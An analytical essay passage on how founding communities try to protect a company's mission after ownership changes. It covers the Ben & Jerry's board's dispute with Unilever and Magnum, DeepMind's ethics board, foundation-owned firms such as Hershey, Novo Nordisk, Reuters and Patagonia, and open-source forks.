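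According to the board's complaint in a 2022 lawsuit, the chief executive proposed closing the factory in Waterbury, Vermont, in 2008. The board objected that this would devastate the local economy and break with the social mission, and Unilever kept the factory open. If the board's objection was the reason, the board had leverage in the full sense, because Unilever gave up a saving that it wanted. But the account is the board's own, and Unilever may have had other reasons.

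The independent directors at times considered suing Unilever for breaking the agreement, but they never did. Settling privately suited both sides, because Unilever had bought a brand whose value lay partly in its independence and the directors had no budget for a long fight.

### The decision on Israeli-occupied territory

An Israeli businessman, Avi Zinger, had made and sold Ben & Jerry's ice cream under license since the late 1980s, including in Israeli settlements in occupied territory. Activists began pressing the company's board to stop those sales around 2014. In 2018 Anuradha Mittal, who ran a nonprofit called the Oakland Institute, became board chair. In 2020 the board told management to plan how to end sales in the settlements.

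Zinger kept selling in the settlements. Israeli law bars businesses from refusing customers because of where they live, so he could not easily serve Tel Aviv and refuse the settlements. In July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew his license when it expired at the end of 2022.

The announcement also showed how little the board controlled. Its directors had wanted a statement that did not mention future sales in Israel, but the chief executive added a sentence promising that the company would stay there "through a different arrangement" and posted it on the company's website. The directors had to send their objection to NBC.

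Politicians and investors in the United States reacted quickly. More than thirty states had laws against doing business with companies that boycott Israel, and at least six of them ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever's securities. Zinger sued. In June 2022 Unilever settled with him by handing over the Hebrew and Arabic versions of the brand and everything else he needed to run the business in Israel and the territories. Zinger, a licensee whose contract was about to end, became an owner who could sell the ice cream indefinitely.

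Fortune (2022) reported that the board voted 5 to 2 to sue, with both of Unilever's appointees against. The directors argued that brand integrity was theirs to protect, and Unilever replied that it had every right to make the deal. The wording gave each side an argument, since it let the board block the chief executive from licensing the brand but did not so plainly cover a sale by the owner. A judge refused to halt the transfer, and the parties settled in December 2022, so no court decided who was right.

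In the settlement Unilever promised to buy almonds from Palestinian farmers and to make two payments of $2.5 million for human rights groups. Mittal would choose the groups, and Unilever could object only on reasonable grounds. It objected to her first choices, which supported the boycott movement against Israel, and an arbitrator ruled in March 2024 that the objection was reasonable. Mittal then chose two similar groups, and Unilever refused again. In November 2024 the board filed a new lawsuit accusing Unilever of withholding the money, blocking four public statements about Gaza and threatening to dissolve the board. Early in 2025 the board added that Unilever had suppressed criticism of President Trump.

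### How the board lost its seats

In March 2025 the board told the court that Unilever had removed the chief executive, David Stever, for supporting the company's activism. Unilever said Stever had resigned voluntarily. Jochanan Senf, who had spent years at Unilever, replaced him.

Unilever next demanded an audit of the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, which gives grants to grassroots groups and had been receiving about $5 million a year. The 2000 agreement had guaranteed the money for only ten years, so for some fifteen years the foundation had depended partly on Unilever's willingness to keep paying. Unilever threatened in April 2025 to stop the payments and, by Fried and Reiter's account, did so in June. The auditors reported conflicts of interest and weak financial controls. According to Reuters' *Ben & Jerry's Foundation may suspend operations after funding cut* (2026), the foundation disputes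 this and says that earlier audits raised no such concerns. The foundation had supported the Oakland Institute while Mittal was a foundation trustee, a link that an auditor would normally ask about.

In December 2025 Unilever spun off its ice cream brands as a listed company, The Magnum Ice Cream Company. Magnum could not dismiss Ben & Jerry's independent directors, so it changed the rules on who could serve. New bylaws limited them to nine years, including years already served, which ended the terms of Mittal, a director since 2008, and two others. The bylaws also required directors to sign Magnum's code of conduct, and the remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign. Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry's Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026) reports six departures from a board of eight. The two who stayed had links to Magnum or Unilever.

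Magnum then told the foundation to leave its offices by July 15, 2026. On that day the foundation, which had three employees, announced that it would suspend operations at the end of the year unless a court restored its funding. Alfred (2026) reported in *Ben & Jerry's Foundation says it will shut down amid legal dispute* that the foundation gave Vermont organizations $600,000 a year in grants.

### The ruling of August 2026

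On August 21, 2026, Judge Kevin Castel in Manhattan dismissed seven of the ten claims in the board's lawsuit and part of an eighth, mostly those about how the owner and the board should run Ben & Jerry's. The directors and the foundation had sued partly in the company's name, and Castel held that the agreement gave them no right to do so. He acknowledged a tension between the board's authority over parts of the company and the limits on its power to sue, but he read the list of the board's powers as complete, and it did not include suing for the company (Inklebarger, 2026, *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry's claims against Unilever*).

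The surviving claims are narrower. Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026) lists two over missed payments, $2.5 million under the settlement and $2 million for the almond farmers. The directors may pursue both on their own behalf, and may also challenge the new eligibility rules for the board. Castel ruled that these plaintiffs could not enforce in court Unilever's promises on free speech and the social mission, without finding that Unilever had kept them.

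Donors to the charities in the previous section usually could not sue either, but an attorney general or insurance commissioner could act for them. Ben & Jerry's was an ordinary for-profit company, and no public official had the job of protecting its mission.

Within a week Magnum named three new independent directors and signaled that it would replace the foundation. Mirza (2026), in *Ben & Jerry's adds three board members to boost social mission*, reported that they had backgrounds in civil rights, environmental and social justice, and free speech. Cohen told Wells-Spackman (2026), in *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch*, that the company had appointed them improperly. A spokesperson answered that the appointments gave Ben & Jerry's the governance the merger agreement required.

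The lawsuits were still running on December 1, 2026, when Brady (2026) interviewed Senf for *The CEO running Ben & Jerry's while its cofounder campaigns*. By then the brand had more than $1 billion in revenue, and Magnum reported that its sales had grown 9% so far that year.

### Can mission guardians do too much?

Lawyers have usually worried that mission guardians will do too little. The company needs new money from investors, its staff often own shares, and a determined founder can be hard to resist, so the guardians gradually put profit ahead of the mission. Fried and Reiter accept this danger and add the opposite one, that guardians will do too much.

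Fried and Reiter argue that investors can tie a manager's pay to the share price, but nobody can write a similar bonus for "benefiting society", because it is too vague to measure well enough. Guardians who choose their own successors also answer to no one who could replace them. They may therefore impose large costs on investors and also act in ways that defeat the mission as they themselves understand it. Fried and Reiter call this combination "double trouble". They argue that the directors of Ben & Jerry's cost Unilever billions and tried to end sales in the occupied territories, but Zinger got the permanent right to sell there.

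They see the same pattern at OpenAI, whose nonprofit board dismissed its chief executive in 2023 and soon had to take him back. They think only these two firms have combined profit-seeking investors with guardians whose mission conflicted sharply with profit and whom the investors could not remove. They predict that few firms will choose such guardians again. Anthropic lets a large majority of shareholders end its guardians' power. This seems sensible to them, though they concede that it also weakens the guardians.

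Two firms are very few to generalize from. Ben & Jerry's had its arrangement for about 25 years and OpenAI has had one for about 7, for a total of two breakdowns in 32 years, or one every 16. If breakdowns happen at random at a steady rate, that record is consistent with a true rate anywhere from one every 4 years to one every 130. Fried and Reiter also leave out companies such as Hershey and Novo Nordisk, whose guardians they consider largely aligned with investors. The distinction is reasonable, but it removes the best-known examples of guardians who lasted.

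The twenty quiet years are harder to interpret. The arrangement may have worked until one board made a reckless decision, or it may never have faced a serious conflict before then, apart perhaps from the factory in 2008. Fried and Reiter allow that guardians might work well for a time, or even indefinitely. Their evidence supports the claim that guardians can fail badly, but it is much less informative about how often they will.

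Fried and Reiter's figures for the harm to investors are weaker than they look. Unilever's shares fell by as much as 6% in the week of the July 2021 announcement, but that week the company also published its results and warned that rising raw material costs would squeeze its profit margins, which would push down any food company's shares. The largest pension fund sale they mention was New York's, at $111 million, less than a tenth of 1% of Unilever's value of about $150 billion. Unilever's chief executive, Alan Jope, announced his retirement in September 2022, after a failed bid for a health products business and the arrival of the activist investor Nelson Peltz on the board. Peltz had urged Jope to end the boycott, so the ice cream dispute probably played some part, but nobody has separated its effect from that of the other causes.

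It is also not clear that the directors went beyond their job. Fried and Reiter argue that the historical mission was about sustainability, philanthropy and farming, and that a stand on Israel was too divisive for a mission the company's articles called "nonpartisan". But the articles, which they quote, also refer to eliminating injustices in "local, national and international communities". A director who believed selling in the settlements was unjust could read that as an instruction. The agreement also let the mission evolve, as long as it stayed consistent with its past.

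Whether the directors achieved the opposite of their aim depends on what would have happened without the boycott. Unilever would presumably have renewed Zinger's license, and the sales in Israel would have continued. The boycott failed to stop those sales and gave Zinger a more secure position, which is a real loss but a smaller one than "the opposite" suggests. The directors lost far more afterwards. By late January 2026 all of them had left the board, and the foundation had lost its income. Those losses support Fried and Reiter's view better than the sales do, though they resulted as much from the owner's response as from the guardians' mistake.

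Fried and Reiter contrast Ben & Jerry's directors, who had limited powers and could not direct the company's money or staff, with OpenAI's, who had full control of the business. The limits on the Ben & Jerry's directors also suggest a different diagnosis, that they had enough power to start a dispute but too little to resolve it. A board with its own budget, a say in choosing the chief executive and a clear right to sue might have reached a compromise in private, because Unilever would have had more to fear from a breach. The obvious objection is that OpenAI's directors had nearly all the powers that Ben & Jerry's directors lacked and still had to back down within days. Legal power was not enough when employees and investors refused to accept its use, as Emerson's dean would have found.

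The owner also had more power than the theory assumes. Fried and Reiter class these guardians as fully protected from investors, yet Magnum removed them with two bylaw changes. Fried and Reiter answer that a court may still find the changes unlawful, and that for more than four years everyone, including Unilever, behaved as if the directors could not be removed. Both points are fair, but if an owner can make guardians ineligible, a founding community may gain only a few years of litigation from a rule that the owner cannot dismiss them.

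### What the founders and former directors say

The former directors blame the owner, Unilever, which they think made a binding promise, found it expensive and broke it. They see the term limits as a disguised way of removing directors. The promise about written requests is their best argument. A rule against dismissing directors gives little protection if the owner can write new conditions of service and apply them to years already served. Ben & Jerry's Foundation's *Refutation of Allegations Against A Mittal and Foundation* (2026) quotes the promise about written requests and rejects the charges of misconduct. Among other things, it objects that Unilever's lawyers organized the audit during the lawsuit.

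Magnum made further accusations in September 2026, when it called Mittal's behavior "abusive, discriminatory and unprofessional," according to Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026). Mittal is suing Unilever and Magnum for defamation and says they set out to discredit her for supporting Palestinian rights. No court has ruled on either side's account.

Greenfield left the company in September 2025 after 47 years, writing that it had lost the independence on which the sale was based. Cohen has stayed to campaign. The Straits Times' *Ben & Jerry's co-founder says brand being 'destroyed' by Magnum* (2026) reports that Cohen accuses Magnum of ruining the brand's future by stopping it from criticizing Trump. The founders now want to separate the brand from Magnum. Neerman's *Long summer boosts sales at Magnum* (2026) treats this as one of the few problems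 in a good quarter for the company.

Senf has breakfast with Cohen every six to eight weeks but points out that Cohen has long had no formal role. Senf also says the company will keep working for refugees in Britain and against hatred in Europe. So some of the social mission has survived, but the owner's chief executive decides how much. Cohen's complaint is about the causes an owner would rather avoid, where the 2000 agreement was supposed to matter most.

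### DeepMind: an ethics board out of public view

The founders of the London AI company DeepMind made a comparable bargain in 2014, although much less of it is public. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman had started the company in 2010, and part of its purpose and first funding came from the early AI safety community. Legg had written a doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence, and in 2011 he told readers of LessWrong, an online forum central to that community, that AI was the greatest risk of the century. Hassabis and Legg met Peter Thiel, one of their first investors, through a conference run by the Singularity Institute, an early AI safety organization. Another early investor, the Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn, later helped found two research and advocacy groups concerned with threats to human survival.

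Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for a reported £400 million. Facebook had also shown interest, which put the founders in a strong position to set conditions. They asked Google to set up an ethics board and to keep DeepMind's technology out of military use. The Economist's magazine *1843* reported in 2019 that the two sides had also signed an agreement giving the ethics board control over any artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities as broad as a person's) DeepMind might build.

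On paper this was a larger concession than Unilever's, because it covered the most valuable thing the company could make. But it would take effect only if DeepMind succeeded, and Google never published the board members' names. The board met in 2015 at SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company. Musk, another early investor in DeepMind, helped start OpenAI as a competitor later that year. Outsiders have no record of the board changing any decision, and without minutes they can't tell whether it ever tried.

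DeepMind's leaders seem to have doubted that the board was enough, since they spent years negotiating for a more independent legal structure. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that they had proposed, among other ideas, a structure used by nonprofits, arguing that no single company should control such powerful technology. At a 2017 retreat in Scotland, they told staff about the plan to separate. Google ended the talks in 2021. Hassabis told employees that a review board of mostly senior Google executives would oversee the ethics of DeepMind's work.

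Before the 2014 sale, the founders could have gone to another buyer. Afterwards their company depended on Google for nearly all its income, and in 2019 it lost about £477 million while Google's parent company forgave £1.1 billion of its debts. Google also had a respectable reason to refuse, because the founders were asking it to keep paying for a laboratory it would no longer control. Unilever could be generous for twenty years with a brand that made up a small part of its sales, but Google had much less room for that once AI became central to its business.

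The founders kept their influence. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory and put Hassabis in charge of both. But he has this influence as a senior manager, so Google can withdraw it, and it gives the AI safety community no say. In February 2025 Google dropped its public pledge not to build AI for weapons. Hassabis co-wrote the post announcing the new principles, and argued in it that democracies should lead in developing AI.

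## Does ownership by a foundation or trust protect a mission?

The directors of Ben & Jerry's and the founders of DeepMind had the same problem because somebody else owned the company. A founder can avoid this by giving the company to a foundation or trust, which has a written purpose and no shareholders of its own. Foundations or trusts control Carlsberg, Bosch, Rolex, the Hershey chocolate company and the Danish drugmaker Novo Nordisk.

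### How a foundation keeps control

Economists call these owners industrial foundations. According to Thomsen's *Foundation Ownership and Firm Performance* (2018), the founder permanently donates shares to the foundation. The board that runs the foundation must follow its charter, which usually sets the goals of preserving and developing the company and spending the dividends on something like research, education or art. The foundation normally ends only if it goes bankrupt.

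A foundation can control a company without owning most of it, because some shares carry extra votes. At Novo Nordisk (2025), each A share has ten votes and each B share of the same size has one. If a foundation holds only A shares, and these make up a fraction *a* of all the company's shares, its portion of the votes is:

10a / (10a + (1 − a))

If the foundation's shares carry ten votes each and B shares carry one, a foundation with a quarter of the shares has 77% of the votes. It would have a majority with any stake above one-eleventh of the shares, or about 9%. A bidder who bought every B share would own three-quarters of the company and collect three-quarters of the dividends, but the foundation could still outvote them. The company can therefore raise money on the stock market while the foundation keeps control. Thomsen notes, however, that large institutional investors have refused in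 recent decades to buy new issues of such shares, so a young company may find this structure hard to copy.

Foundation boards mostly choose their own successors, as the independent directors of Ben & Jerry's did. In some Danish foundations, the founding family or a learned academy appoints members. Thomsen found no sign that companies do worse when boards choose their own members, and if anything they do slightly better financially. But appointments matter more than returns to a founding community, because the right to appoint board members is one of the few ways it could keep leverage over a foundation.

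Denmark also has a public supervisor, the Foundation Authority, which can demand information, refuse changes to a charter and replace a board. Although it rarely replaces a board and can't overrule business decisions, it still provides more outside oversight than Ben & Jerry's had.

The United States has few foundations that control companies, partly because of tax law. American law imposes heavy penalties on foundations that control 20% or more of a business (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018, *Industrial Foundations as Longterm Owners*). Congress made an exception in 2018 for foundations that own an entire company and give away all its profits.

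### What the Danish studies found

Denmark has enough foundation-owned firms to study statistically. Thomsen estimates that they account for about 5% of the country's jobs, half its research and development and 70% of its stock market value. Thomsen and colleagues used the official register of industrial foundations to identify 394 non-financial firms that foundations owned in 2003, and followed them until 2012 alongside roughly 50,000 other Danish companies.

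| | Foundation-owned firms | Other firms |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of employees | 817 | 38 |
| Owners' capital as a share of assets | 52% | 42% |
| Estimated chance of surviving past age 40 | 30% | 10% |
| Firms alive at 30 that are gone by 60 | 30% | 80% |

The 40-year comparison overstates the advantage of foundation ownership. A founder typically sets up a foundation around 30 years after starting the company, often when looking for a successor, so companies that receive one have already survived the most dangerous years. A company that fails at age 12 never gets a foundation and counts among the other firms. Comparing companies between ages 30 and 60 removes much of this bias, and the gap is still large.

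Large companies fail less often than small ones, so Thomsen and colleagues ran a separate analysis of closures and takeovers that accounted for size, profit and industry. The odds that a foundation-owned firm would close or be taken over in a given year were about 36% lower than for other firms, and about 58% lower among firms with at least 100 employees. The difference between foundation-owned and family-owned firms was not statistically significant. Committed owners seem to keep companies going, whether they are foundations or families, though a family's commitment may not last if the heirs disagree.

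Thomsen and colleagues acknowledge that causation may run the other way. Founders who already plan for the long term may choose foundations, perhaps because they believe their company suits one.

The same problem affects the evidence on profits. Schröder and Thomsen (2025), in *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance*, compared listed foundation-owned firms in many countries with firms of similar size in the same industries, using 296 companies and data from 2001 to 2020. The foundation-owned firms earned 12.1% a year on their assets, before interest, tax and depreciation, compared with 10% for the others. Investors also valued them more highly, at 1.63 times the book value of their assets compared with 1.32. Standard economic theory predicts the opposite, because a foundation's board members don't get richer when the company does well.

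Schröder and Thomsen accept that founders of promising companies are more likely to set up foundations. But they point out that the foundations in their sample had held their stakes for 44 years on average, and argue that no founder can foresee profits that far ahead. This is a reasonable reply, but a company can have lasting advantages that predate the foundation, such as a strong brand or a culture of careful research. Earlier studies that included small and unlisted firms had more mixed results. One that covered all Danish foundation-owned companies from 2000 to 2012 found that they had lower returns and slower growth than other companies, and that only the large ones did better.

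Industrial foundations paid for much of this research. Schröder and Thomsen thank nine of them, and Thomsen also had a grant from the Novo Nordisk Foundation. The survival study originally left out its funding, but *Corrigendum* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2019) later disclosed that it too had grants from nine foundations. The data and methods are as open to criticism as those of other studies, and Thomsen also reports unflattering results, but independent researchers have done little to check the work.

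None of these figures measures whether a company kept a social purpose. A brewery that survives for 150 years has kept its founder's promise if the promise was to preserve the brewery. But if a founding community wanted a company to provide something, such as cheap medicine or honest news, the company has to survive to provide it and could also survive without doing so.

The closest evidence on corporate purpose comes from *Foundation Ownership and Sustainability* (2025), in which Schröder and Thomsen compared environmental, social and governance ratings of listed companies between 2003 and 2020. Foundation-owned firms scored higher, especially on the environmental and social parts, and kept up this work during the financial crisis. The ratings cover things like emissions and working conditions, so they suggest that foundations make decent owners in general, but they don't measure whether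 a company has stayed loyal to its original cause. Schröder and Thomsen also found that foundation-owned firms were more likely to publish a statement of purpose beyond profit, but this is weak evidence that they stay true to it, because such statements are easy to publish.

Fried and Reiter argue that Hershey and Novo Nordisk are stable because their owners exist largely to receive the company's profits and spend them on a good cause, so higher profits serve both the mission and investors. They contrast this with the OpenAI Foundation, whose purpose may require the company to give up profit. On this view, Hershey's stability is weak evidence of what a foundation would do if it had to choose between profit and its mission.

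### Hershey: the trustees try to sell

Milton Hershey built his chocolate factory in rural Pennsylvania in the early 1900s and put up a town around it. In 1909 he and his wife Catherine, who had no children, founded a boarding school for orphan boys, and in 1918 he gave the school's trust nearly all his shares in the company. The school now takes boys and girls from poor families. The trustees choose their own successors, and the trust has about 80% of the company's votes, enough to elect most of the directors.

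By 2002 more than half of the trust's money was in Hershey shares. Trustees are supposed to spread their risks, and the state attorney general's office had encouraged this trust's trustees to do so. In July news broke that they were looking for a buyer for the whole company, and the share price jumped from $62.50 to $78.30.

People in the town had assumed that the trust would never sell. Workers, retired managers and local businesses held rallies and collected signatures. They were joined by alumni of the school, who had already been fighting the trustees over how it was run. The trust deed gave the town no right to object, but Pennsylvania's attorney general, Mike Fisher, had standing to sue because his office supervises charities. He was also running for governor that autumn. He asked a court to block the sale, and a judge issued a preliminary injunction in early September. The trustees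 kept collecting bids, and the chewing gum maker Wrigley offered $12.5 billion. On September 17 they voted 10 to 7 to reject the offer and keep the company.

Many of the trustees left soon afterwards. Pennsylvania also changed its law to require trustees in this position to notify the attorney general before selling control and to consider how a sale would affect the community.

In a 2008 study of Hershey's share price, the legal scholars Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff concluded that stopping the sale had destroyed about $2.7 billion in shareholder value, of which roughly $850 million belonged to the trust. By their account, blocking the sale benefited the town at the expense of the poor children the trust's school serves. However, a takeover price doesn't measure value to society, because buyers pay partly for the chance to close duplicate factories and offices, which would have hurt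 people in Hershey. The school was also already very rich. Still, Klick and Sitkoff's argument is hard to dismiss if the trust's only purpose is the school.

Fried and Reiter say the trustees' duty is to keep money flowing to the school and its pupils. As their theory predicts, the trust and the outside investors agreed in 2002, and both stood to gain from selling. Their conflict was with the town. So the trust structure protected the school's claim on the company but did little for the other people the founder had cared about. An official who had a veto and was running for office saved them. CareFirst's subscribers depended on Maryland's insurance commissioner in much the same way.

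Their victory has partly lasted. In 2016 Hershey rejected an offer of about $23 billion from the food company Mondelez, and its headquarters are still in the town. But the trust didn't preserve every job. In 2007 Hershey announced a plan to cut about 1,500 and open a factory in Mexico.

### Novo Nordisk: a foundation uses its votes

Novo Nordisk, which makes insulin and the weight-loss drug Wegovy, grew out of a laboratory that Danish researchers set up in 1923 to produce insulin. The Novo Nordisk Foundation owns just over a quarter of the company's shares and has more than 70% of the votes (Novo Nordisk Foundation, 2025). Fried and Reiter list the foundation's four objectives: to provide a stable basis for the company's business and research, and to support medical research, diabetes hospitals in Denmark, and scientific, humanitarian and social causes.

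Wegovy briefly made Novo Nordisk the most valuable company in Europe. Its American rival Eli Lilly then overtook it, and by October 2025 Novo's shares had fallen 56% in a year. That summer the company had replaced its chief executive with Mike Doustdar, who planned to cut 11% of its staff.

The foundation's board wanted to replace much of the company's board as well. The directors offered a smaller change that would add some new skills and keep some continuity. On October 21 the chair, Helge Lund, announced that the two sides had found no common ground. In the company's statement (Novo Nordisk, 2025), Lund gave the foundation's voting majority as one reason for calling a shareholder meeting. Lund and six other directors then stood down. Lars Rebien Sørensen, who chaired the foundation and had run the company until 2016, became chair in November.

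The stated reasons were commercial. Sørensen told analysts that the board had been too slow to see how the American market was changing. *Novo chairman to step down in board rift over pace of change* (Hipwell and Parker, 2025) quotes him calling the failure to stop the company's overexpansion "a huge failure". Neither the foundation nor the directors suggested that the company had neglected patients or research. A commercial rescue did fall within the foundation's mission, because its first objective is to provide a "stable basis" for the company, but any large shareholder worried about its investment could have given the same reasons.

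The episode does show that the foundation has real power, because the directors resisted but gave way before anyone had voted. The survival study also suggests that foundations are patient owners who still act when a company does badly. Among ordinary Danish firms, executives left foundation-owned companies less often in normal years, but after a loss their departures rose more sharply than at other firms, especially family firms, where owners may find it harder to dismiss a relative.

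Danish law lets employees elect some of a company's directors, and the four chosen by Novo Nordisk's staff kept their seats when almost all the other directors left. Sørensen now chairs both the company and the foundation that is supposed to supervise it. This reduces what Thomsen calls "managerial distance," the degree to which the two are run separately. The foundation wants him to hand over to a new chair after only two or three years.

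Insulin prices would have been a better test of the original cause. Novo Nordisk and its two main competitors raised their American list prices for years, while some patients rationed their doses. Middlemen took much of the increase through rebates, so the company gained less than the rise in list prices. In 2023, under heavy political pressure, Novo Nordisk announced cuts of up to 75% on several products. There is no public record that the foundation asked the company to charge less, and nothing in the four objectives required it to.

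### Reuters: trustees waive their own rule

Reuters had a different kind of protection, a trust with no part in running the business. The British newspapers that owned the news agency, and were also its customers, set up the trust in 1941 to protect the agency from wartime government influence. The first principle of the trust agreement was that Reuters should never pass into the hands of any one interest, group or faction. The others included requirements that its news be independent and free from bias.

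When Reuters went public in 1984, its newspaper owners created a single special share, the Founders Share, to replace their joint ownership, and gave it to a company run by trustees. No shareholder was supposed to hold 15% or more of Reuters. If anyone tried to gain control, the trustees could use the Founders Share to outvote every other shareholder.

In 2007 the Canadian information company Thomson offered about £8.7 billion for Reuters. The Thomson family would own around 53% of the combined company through its holding company, Woodbridge, which the first principle forbade. The trustees could have stopped the merger but allowed it. Their chair, Pehr Gyllenhammar, said that the future of Reuters came before the principles, which would mean nothing if the agency was too weak to survive alone.

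This was a generous reading of the company's position. Reuters had made a loss in 2002 and faced strong competition from Bloomberg, but it was profitable again by 2007. In return, Woodbridge agreed to vote as the trustees directed on any matter they considered a threat to the principles, and its exemption lasts only while the Thomson family controls it. The merger went ahead in April 2008, and the Founders Share still exists at Thomson Reuters.

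The trustees failed if their mission was dispersed ownership, which they gave up the first time a serious buyer appeared. If it was unbiased news, they may have replaced one safeguard with another, and the family's promise has apparently never needed enforcing in public. The trustees had a veto but no money, so they could refuse a buyer but not offer Reuters another source of capital. A foundation with large holdings of its own can at least decline to sell and wait. Gyllenhammar's reasoning would also justify waiving any principle whenever the company looks weak enough, and buyers tend to come at those times.

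### Patagonia: no investors to object

Yvon Chouinard, a climber who sold his own climbing gear, founded the outdoor clothing company Patagonia in 1973. In September 2022 he and his family gave it away. The voting shares, about 2% of the total, went to the Patagonia Purpose Trust, which exists to keep the company to its environmental commitments. The other 98%, which have no votes, went to the Holdfast Collective, a nonprofit that spends the dividends it receives on fighting climate change and protecting land. Holdfast's legal form allows political campaigning, so the family got no tax deduction for this gift.

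Dividing the shares this way addresses a problem at Hershey, where the trustees have both the votes and a duty to raise money for the school, so a high enough offer gives them a reason to sell. At Patagonia, the people who decide whether to sell wouldn't receive the money, and the nonprofit that would receive it has no vote. Bosch has a similar structure. A charitable foundation owns about 94% of the shares but doesn't control the company, and a separate trust has 93% of the votes.

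Patagonia expected in 2022 to pay Holdfast about $100 million a year. *Magnum owns Ben & Jerry's* (Bronner, Bronner and Gellert, 2026) reports that Holdfast had given away more than $210 million by May 2026, a little under $60 million a year. Gellert is Patagonia's chief executive, so the figure comes from an interested party, and it excludes money Holdfast has received but not yet spent. Even so, the donations show where surplus has gone, and they are much larger than those of most companies with a cause.

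Patagonia's founding community of climbers and environmental activists has no formal role in the company, the trust or the nonprofit, all of which the Chouinard family still guides. An attorney general oversees charities, but a purpose trust generally depends on whoever its own documents name to enforce it, and the family wrote those documents. Patagonia's calm since 2022 is therefore better evidence about the family than about the structure.

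Patagonia also complicates Fried and Reiter's explanation. They group it with Bosch and Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, as companies with a mission-driven controlling owner and no outside investors. Such a company can give up profit for its cause without anyone suing or selling in protest, so it can avoid conflict even when its mission and profit diverge. But it must grow on its own earnings and loans. Patagonia could do this after five decades in business with nearly $1.5 billion in sales, but a company that needs billions from investors before it makes a profit could not.

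The claim holds up better for companies that do have investors. Novo Nordisk's foundation acted decisively when the share price fell, but took no visible part in the argument over insulin prices. Reuters' trustees made an exception to their first principle when a merger promised a stronger business. Schröder and Thomsen found that foundation-owned firms without a stock market listing invested more than listed foundation-owned firms of similar size and industry, and earned about 3.4 percentage points more on their assets. The researchers attribute the difference to pressure from outside shareholders for quick earnings. If that explanation is right, outside shareholders influence a company even when a foundation can outvote them.

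## What does the right to copy the code give an open-source community?

Patagonia could put its cause above profit because it had no outside investors to object. Most open-source software companies do have investors, but their founding communities have a protection that the people of Hershey lacked, an open license. The license lets anyone use, change and redistribute a program's source code, the text that programmers write, and the company can't revoke it for versions already released. If the company later does something the community won't accept, people can copy the last open version and continue it independently as a fork.

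Developers can fork a project, meaning copy its code and develop it separately, without winning a vote, filing a lawsuit or finding a sympathetic attorney general. The programmer David Wheeler, quoted in Foster's *The New Dynamics of Open Source* (2024), compares a fork to a vote of no confidence or a strike, because the people who start one are asking other developers to abandon the current leaders. Forks are still rare. Copying the code takes minutes, but somebody then has to fix its bugs and security holes for years.

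### What a fork leaves behind

An open license covers copyright, but a project's name is usually a trademark that its owner keeps. VentureBeat's *Elastic CEO reflects on Amazon spat, license switch* mentions a fork of the database tool Presto that was called PrestoSQL until Facebook claimed the name and the developers had to rename it Trino. Anyone who searched for Presto found the old project.

Many programs also rely on servers that the company runs. Terraform, for example, which companies use to set up their cloud computing, automatically downloads its add-ons from a registry run by its maker, HashiCorp. When developers forked Terraform in 2023, HashiCorp changed the registry's terms to allow downloads only for use with Terraform, so the fork, OpenTofu, had to build its own registry.

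The paid staff also usually stay with the company after a fork. HashiCorp's regular developers wrote 93% of the lines added to Terraform in the year before the fork, by Foster's count, and the people who started OpenTofu had to learn the code from scratch. But they could start from the existing code, while a group that leaves a company without an open license to its code, as the founders of Anthropic left OpenAI, has to rebuild the work.

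### How a company changes the license

Programmers who contribute to an open-source project normally own the copyright in what they write, unless an employer does. A company that wants to relicense the project, meaning release later versions under a stricter license, therefore needs rights over other people's code.

A contributor agreement is a contract that outsiders must accept before the company takes their code. Some agreements transfer the copyright to the company, and others let it publish the code under any terms it likes. Contributors sign because they want the project to use their work, often years before anyone thinks of changing the license. The usual alternative is a developer certificate of origin, in which contributors only confirm that they have the right to submit the code under the project's existing license.

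The company may not need a contributor agreement to relicense the code if the original license is permissive. Licenses such as BSD and Apache let anyone, including the company, put the code into a product with stricter terms. A "copyleft" license such as the GNU General Public License (GPL) doesn't, because anyone who distributes a changed version must use the same license. Redis, a program that keeps data in a computer's memory for fast access, had a BSD license, so its owner could relicense it without a contributor agreement.

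A community is safest with a copyleft license and many copyright owners. The founder of Linux told O'Mahony (2003), in *Guarding the Commons*, that a couple of hundred people held copyrights in its kernel, the core of the operating system, which made changing the license "practically impossible". If 200 people own parts of a program and each independently has a 99% chance of agreeing to a change, the chance that all of them agree is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. The project could rewrite the code of anyone who refused, but it would first have to find every owner, and some may have died or changed their email address.

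Foster counted about 18 projects that companies had moved from open to restrictive licenses since 2018. The companies usually complained that Amazon and other cloud providers sold the software as a service and gave little back. Investors also wanted more revenue. The computer scientist Dirk Riehle, whom Foster quotes, thought companies do this when they "need the goodwill of open source less urgently than before", which is close to a definition of commercial independence.

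### Five forks

| Project and fork | Who left | Who paid them | What the company did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenOffice, LibreOffice (2010) | Most developers outside Oracle | Linux companies such as Novell and Red Hat | Kept the name, then gave it and the code to another foundation |
| Node.js, io.js (2014) | Most of the leading developers | Several small companies that built on Node.js | Handed the project to a foundation, and the two merged |
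| Elasticsearch, OpenSearch (2021) | Almost nobody except Amazon's staff | Amazon | Added an open license after three and a half years |
| Terraform, OpenTofu (2023) | Users who had not written its code | Smaller rivals of HashiCorp | Kept the restrictive license |
| Redis, Valkey (2024) | All the regular outside contributors | Amazon, Tencent, Huawei, Ericsson and others | Added an open license after 13 months |

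OpenOffice was a free alternative to Microsoft Office. Sun Microsystems published its code in 2000 and required contributors to share their copyright with the company. Oracle bought Sun in early 2010, and that September a group of developers set up The Document Foundation, started LibreOffice, and invited Oracle to join and donate the OpenOffice name. Oracle refused, and its employees asked the members of the OpenOffice community council who had joined the foundation to step down from the council. Most versions of Linux soon switched to LibreOffice, and in April 2011 Oracle announced that it would stop selling its commercial version of OpenOffice.

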